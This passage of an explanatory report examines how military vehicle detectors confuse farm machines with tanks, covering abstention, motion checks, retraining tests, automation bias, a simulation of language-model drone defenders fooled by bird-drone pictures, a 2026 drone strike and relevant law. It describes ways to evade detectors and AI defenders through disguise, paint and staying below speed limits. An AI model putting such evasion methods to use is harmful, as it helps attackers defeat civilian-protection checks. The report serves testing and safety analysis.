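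Padmanaban and Feng attribute the decline mainly to abstention rather than to wrong labels. The system did abstain more often, but the share of minivans with a wrong label also tripled. Of the minivans it labeled, 25% were wrong at the new sites, compared with 7% in Ann Arbor. With only 16 minivans, all these figures are very uncertain. Across all six types, the new sites had 18 unknowns and 17 wrong labels among 311 vehicles, so the system abstained on some difficult cases but mislabeled about as many vehicles.

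Look-alikes are harder for this method than a known class in new conditions, such as a minivan at a new site, because they can score well above the cut-off. In the invented test of 500 farm and 500 military vehicles, suppose the software sends every alarm scoring below 0.9 to a person. The person checks 150 of the 510 alarms, of which 122 are military vehicles and 28 are farm vehicles. The other 32 false alarms score 0.9 or above and go unchecked.

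### A second cue such as motion

A working harvester usually moves slowly up and down a field in parallel strips. If a camera or radar follows a vehicle for several minutes, software can check whether its path fits the detector's label. The path doesn't depend on the vehicle's tracks, hull or paint, so it can correct errors that a better look at those features would not.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested a motion check for protecting ports against uncrewed attack boats disguised as civilian vessels. The check compares a vessel's overall speed and the speed at which it approaches the protected site with limits for the type of vessel identified by camera. Exceeding either limit triggers an alarm. For a recreational boat, the limits are 21.9 knots for overall speed and 10.9 knots for approach speed.

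The check also raised false alarms on 37 of 757 approaches (4.9%) in recorded civilian traffic. It flagged 31 of the 253 approaches by recreational boats (12.3%), but only about 1.2% of approaches by all other vessels. Fast recreational boats are also the most plausible disguise for an attacker, so the false alarms were most frequent for the type of vessel the check is most needed for. The tracks came from ships' transponders instead of radar, and Reifschneider warns that real radar would add noise, broken tracks and mismatches with the camera.

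That check looks for threats among vessels that the camera classifies as harmless. A farm-vehicle check would do the reverse and clear vehicles that the detector classifies as military, so its main drawback would be missed targets. Suppose it clears 80% of the harvesters that cause false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the military vehicles that the detector finds. A false alarm rate of 12% would fall to 2.4%, while recall would fall from 90% to 85.5%. The check can't clear a parked harvester, and a tank driver who knows about it could drive like a farmer. The disguised boats could similarly avoid detection by staying below both limits, though their approach took longer.

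### Does the fix work on other machines?

A detector that has learned to ignore tractors and harvesters may still report a sprayer as a tank. To check for this, the tester retrains the detector with tractors and harvesters as the only farm vehicles, then tests it on sprayers and telehandlers, which must not appear in the training images even in the background. The test also needs tractors and harvesters the detector hasn't seen, to show how well retraining works on those types of machine, and real military vehicles, to show whether the detector now misses more of them. All three groups should come from the same kinds of scene.

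The tester should report the results twice, once at the original threshold and once at a new threshold that restores the original recall. The tester chooses the second threshold on separate images. Invented results for 300 vehicles in each farm group and 500 military vehicles show why both are necessary:

| Result | Before retraining | After, same threshold | After, same recall |
|---|---|---|---|
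| False alarms on new tractors and harvesters | 36 (12%) | 6 (2%) | 9 (3%) |
| False alarms on sprayers and telehandlers | 36 (12%) | 21 (7%) | 30 (10%) |
| Missed military vehicles | 50 (10%) | 75 (15%) | 50 (10%) |

At the same recall, the fix still reduces false alarms on tractors and harvesters, but false alarms on sprayers and telehandlers fall only from 36 to 30. The fix seems to work well on sprayers and telehandlers at the same threshold, but part of that improvement comes from the detector reporting fewer objects of every kind, and it misses 25 more military vehicles.

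That last difference could be due to chance. Because both versions of the detector see the same vehicles, the tester can count how many results changed in each direction. If retraining removed ten false alarms and created four new ones, that would be weak evidence of any improvement, because fourteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

Retraining can also change a detector in ways unrelated to look-alikes. The tester can check this by retraining a second copy for just as long on only the original images. If false alarms on sprayers fall equally in both copies, the tractor and harvester images did not contribute to the drop.

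Wu and colleagues found some evidence that such a fix can generalise. In their main experiment, false detections of near objects in the driving test fell by 81% even though the retraining and test classes were different. But with the everyday classes, some close look-alikes were still misclassified after both retraining and filtering, including a white tiger cub reported as a cat and a narrow bench reported as a chair. A fix might also carry over from harvesters to sprayers but not from sprayers to harvesters, so the tester should repeat the experiment with the groups swapped.

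## What does a test result say about use in the field?

A good result on a look-alike test shows that a detector rarely reports the tested kinds of farm machine as military vehicles under the tested conditions. Buyers or commanders might also take it to mean that the detector rarely makes this mistake with any civilian vehicle, or that a weapon or surveillance system can use it safely. Each claim needs different evidence:

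| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Few errors on these farm machines | A look-alike test with enough different machines, plus recall on matched military vehicles |
| Few errors on all civilian vehicles | A count of false alarms on ordinary traffic in the places and seasons of use |
| Safe use in a weapon or surveillance system | Tests of the whole system, including disguised targets, navigation, human review and the action that follows an alarm |

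Even the claim about the tested machines can change its meaning in the field. A test may count one photograph of each harvester, while a drone's camera may record the same harvester in hundreds of frames. If the false alarm rate is 1% per look and the looks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in k looks is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

If a detector has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each time it looks at a farm machine, and the looks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 looks is 18%. If the detector always gives the same result for the same machine, the probability stays at 1%. For successive video frames, the probability is somewhere in between, so the tester should also film whole passes over farm machines and count the machines that cause at least one alarm.

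### From farm machines to all civilian traffic

Testers can't list every civilian vehicle that might appear in the field, but they can run the detector on flights over the area of use, take no action on its reports, and have people label every vehicle in the recordings. The sample then includes vehicles that nobody thought to test, roughly in proportion to how common they are. If 3,000 different civilian vehicles cause no false alarms, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 0.1%.

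A detector can have a rate that low and still fail on every vehicle of a rare type. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is a mobile crane, and the detector reports every crane as military. The overall false alarm rate is only 0.1%, and a random sample of 3,000 vehicles has a 5% chance of containing no cranes. The tester therefore needs both the traffic recordings and a separate test of machines chosen because they resemble the targets.

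The result also applies only to places like those in the recordings. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. In their example, a system trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe may do worse in the tropics, and engineers can worsen the problem by repeatedly adjusting the system to improve its European test results. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, but the landmine detectors that lost accuracy between Italy and the United States show that the concern is realistic.

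Test results also become less reliable with age. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a long conflict changes the environment a system was trained for. If farmers weld steel plates onto their tractors to protect against mines, those tractors may look more like armoured vehicles than any machine in the original test did. The tester should repeat the test after such a change, and whenever engineers change the model, the camera or the operating threshold.

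### Why disguise needs its own test

A harvester's shape does not depend on the detector, so a tester can sample existing harvesters and estimate how often they cause false alarms. But an opponent who disguises a vehicle can try several disguises and keep the one that works. If each disguise has a 5% chance of fooling the detector, independently of the others, an opponent who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. The opponent can then use it on every vehicle, so the average success rate of 5% would greatly understate the danger.

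An ordinary harvester can cause a false alarm, but disguise usually causes a missed target, as when a tank is made to look like a harvester. Paint can also cause missed targets without imitating anything. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) describes military vehicles with paint that makes them look unlike a classifier's training images.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) describes an October 2026 simulation that included both harmless objects and disguised attackers. Language models controlled four defenders that tried to keep four intruders out of a protected area. One bird and two civilian drones also flew towards the area, and a collision with any of them disabled the defender. For each object, the models received its position and speed as text, along with a reference picture.

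The researchers compared a low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a more capable one, GPT-6.1 Sol. In some teams, one model acted as commander and assigned all the defenders. In others, each defender had its own model, which adjusted the defender's bids for targets. Each of the five team setups played five episodes.

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better than Gemini at leaving harmless objects alone. Its two teams lost no defenders to them, while the three Gemini teams lost 12 of their 60 defenders, 11 of them to civilian drones. Ullah and colleagues then replaced the pictures of the intruders with ones of drones built from stuffed birds. The table shows how GPT-6.1 Sol's teams responded. "Ignored" is the share of the model's decisions about intruders that left an intruder without a pursuer or gave no value to pursuing it.

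| Picture of the intruders | Commander | Bidding team |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 16% ignored, 14 of 20 destroyed | 1% ignored, 20 of 20 destroyed |
| Bird drone | 61% ignored, 2 of 20 destroyed | 59% ignored, 4 of 20 destroyed |
| Bird drone, with a warning | 25% ignored, 14 of 20 destroyed | 0% ignored, 14 of 20 destroyed |

With the bird pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol ignored a larger share of the intruders than any Gemini team ignored or gave a low priority. It was therefore the worst at recognising the disguise, although it did best with real birds and civilian drones. This is likely because a model that reliably ignores birds also ignores a drone that it mistakes for a bird. Similarly, a military vehicle detector that has learned to ignore harvesters could miss a tank that looks like one.

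The disguise wasn't especially good. The bird drone isn't flying in any of the four pictures. A person is holding it in two, and it stands on an office desk in another. The intruders also often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone can, and the models had data on their speeds. The models still ignored or gave low priority to 10% to 56% of these fast intruders, depending on the team, so a motion check can help only if the system uses the motion data.

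The models' instructions included a one-sentence warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. It helped GPT-6.1 Sol far more than Gemini, whose commander still ignored 42% of the intruders. But the warning named the exact disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle disguises that nobody expects. It would also be useful to check whether such a warning makes a model chase real birds.

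Ullah and colleagues describe their simulation as deliberately simplified. Its pictures are not camera views, and its percentages are uncertain because there were only five episodes per team. The models also choose which objects to pursue, while an ordinary detector only draws boxes and assigns scores. The simulation shows that models can do well with harmless objects and still do badly with disguised ones, but its percentages can't be used to predict how often a detector would confuse harvesters and tanks.

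### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded next to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which found evidence that the drone's onboard software chose its own target. According to Ukrainian investigators, people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software would look for an object it was trained to recognise, probably a propane tank.

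The investigators found a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer in the drone, but no antenna for contact with an operator. The missing antenna is weak evidence of autonomous targeting, because a drone without one could simply be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The code on the unencrypted computer is better evidence, because Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

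These findings come mainly from one side in the war. The reporters photographed minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product, but neither shows what the code did. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, said that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

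The strike is good evidence that armies are using onboard target classifiers, but no account of it describes the software mistaking one object for another. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building, which The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона* reports it failed to get round on its way to the petrol station.

A perfect result on a look-alike test would not have prevented the crash into the wall. It also would not have made the attack safe if the drone had reached the propane tanks, because recognising the tanks correctly doesn't protect the people standing near them. To judge whether such a weapon is safe to use, testers must also examine how it navigates, which objects its makers told it to attack, and whether it can stop an attack when civilians are nearby.

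One Ukrainian drone expert said the software had learned to track objects in virtual reality. If so, a tester would need to try it on real objects as well as simulated ones.

### Would a person catch the mistake?

A confident false alarm can cause harm even when a person reviews it, because the reviewer may accept the computer's advice without checking it carefully enough. This tendency is called automation bias. Experiments with pilots in flight simulators and doctors reading medical images have found that wrong advice can lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Those tasks differ from checking vehicle labels, so the experiments don't show how often a reviewer would correct a harvester labelled as a tank. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list overtrust in AI among the risks of military systems, but they don't measure it.

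The reviewer also needs enough information to correct the label. A person who sees only the same 14-pixel blur as the detector may have no reason to reject a score of 0.95.

A tester can measure the effect of the label by showing reviewers pictures of harvesters and tanks with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Each reviewer sees each vehicle only once and gets only as much time as in the field. The test must include tanks because a reviewer who distrusts every label will also reject correct alarms.

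Suppose reviewers call 5% of harvesters military without a label, but 30% when the label reads "armoured vehicle, 0.95". If the same percentages apply to the 60 false alarms in the invented test of 500 farm vehicles, reviewers would accept 18 of them as military instead of three. The tester can then repeat the experiment with a displayed score of 0.6. If reviewers accept the wrong label just as often, better calibration won't help them catch the error.

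The mix of pictures also matters. Where farm vehicles far outnumber military ones, most alarms may be false, and reviewers may start to dismiss real targets. If false alarms are very rare, reviewers may stop looking closely. A test with equal numbers of correct and wrong labels could therefore be misleading about how reviewers behave in the field.

It also matters whether the system needs a person's approval to attack or attacks unless a person stops it. If an inattentive reviewer does nothing, a false alarm leads to an attack only in the second case. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors.

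A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the doctrine cautions the military against relying too heavily on AI results without human control.

### Does the law require look-alike tests?

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, but it doesn't specify a look-alike test. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, allows attacks only on military objectives and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. States that have joined it must also check whether a new weapon would break international law. The treaty sets no maximum false alarm rate and lets each state choose how to test. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts the duty to distinguish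 as binding.

A look-alike test can provide evidence for such a check, since a weapon that often mistakes harvesters for tanks would be hard to use lawfully on farmland. But whether an object is a lawful target can depend on its use as well as its appearance. A tractor towing a howitzer may be a lawful target, even though "tractor" is the correct label.

Overconfidence creates another legal problem. The treaty requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is not in military use if there is doubt. A farm tractor would probably count as such an object. An operator who sees only the label "armoured vehicle" and a score of 0.95 may not realise there is any doubt.

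The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires rigorous and realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for further tests.

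The directive's policy section doesn't mention look-alikes or set a limit on false alarms. But a test without farm machines would hardly be realistic for a weapon that will operate over farmland. The reference to countermeasures is a reason to test disguised vehicles too, so good results with harvesters would satisfy only part of the requirement.

The directive also aims to reduce "unintended engagements". The older 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines these as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. An attack on a harvester that the software mistook for a tank would fit this definition. The 2012 text also lists decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure.

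These rules may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and in July Just Security described it as still pending.

The 2023 text doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so its testing rules don't cover an unarmed surveillance drone that reports a harvester as a tank, even though an artillery crew might fire based on that report.
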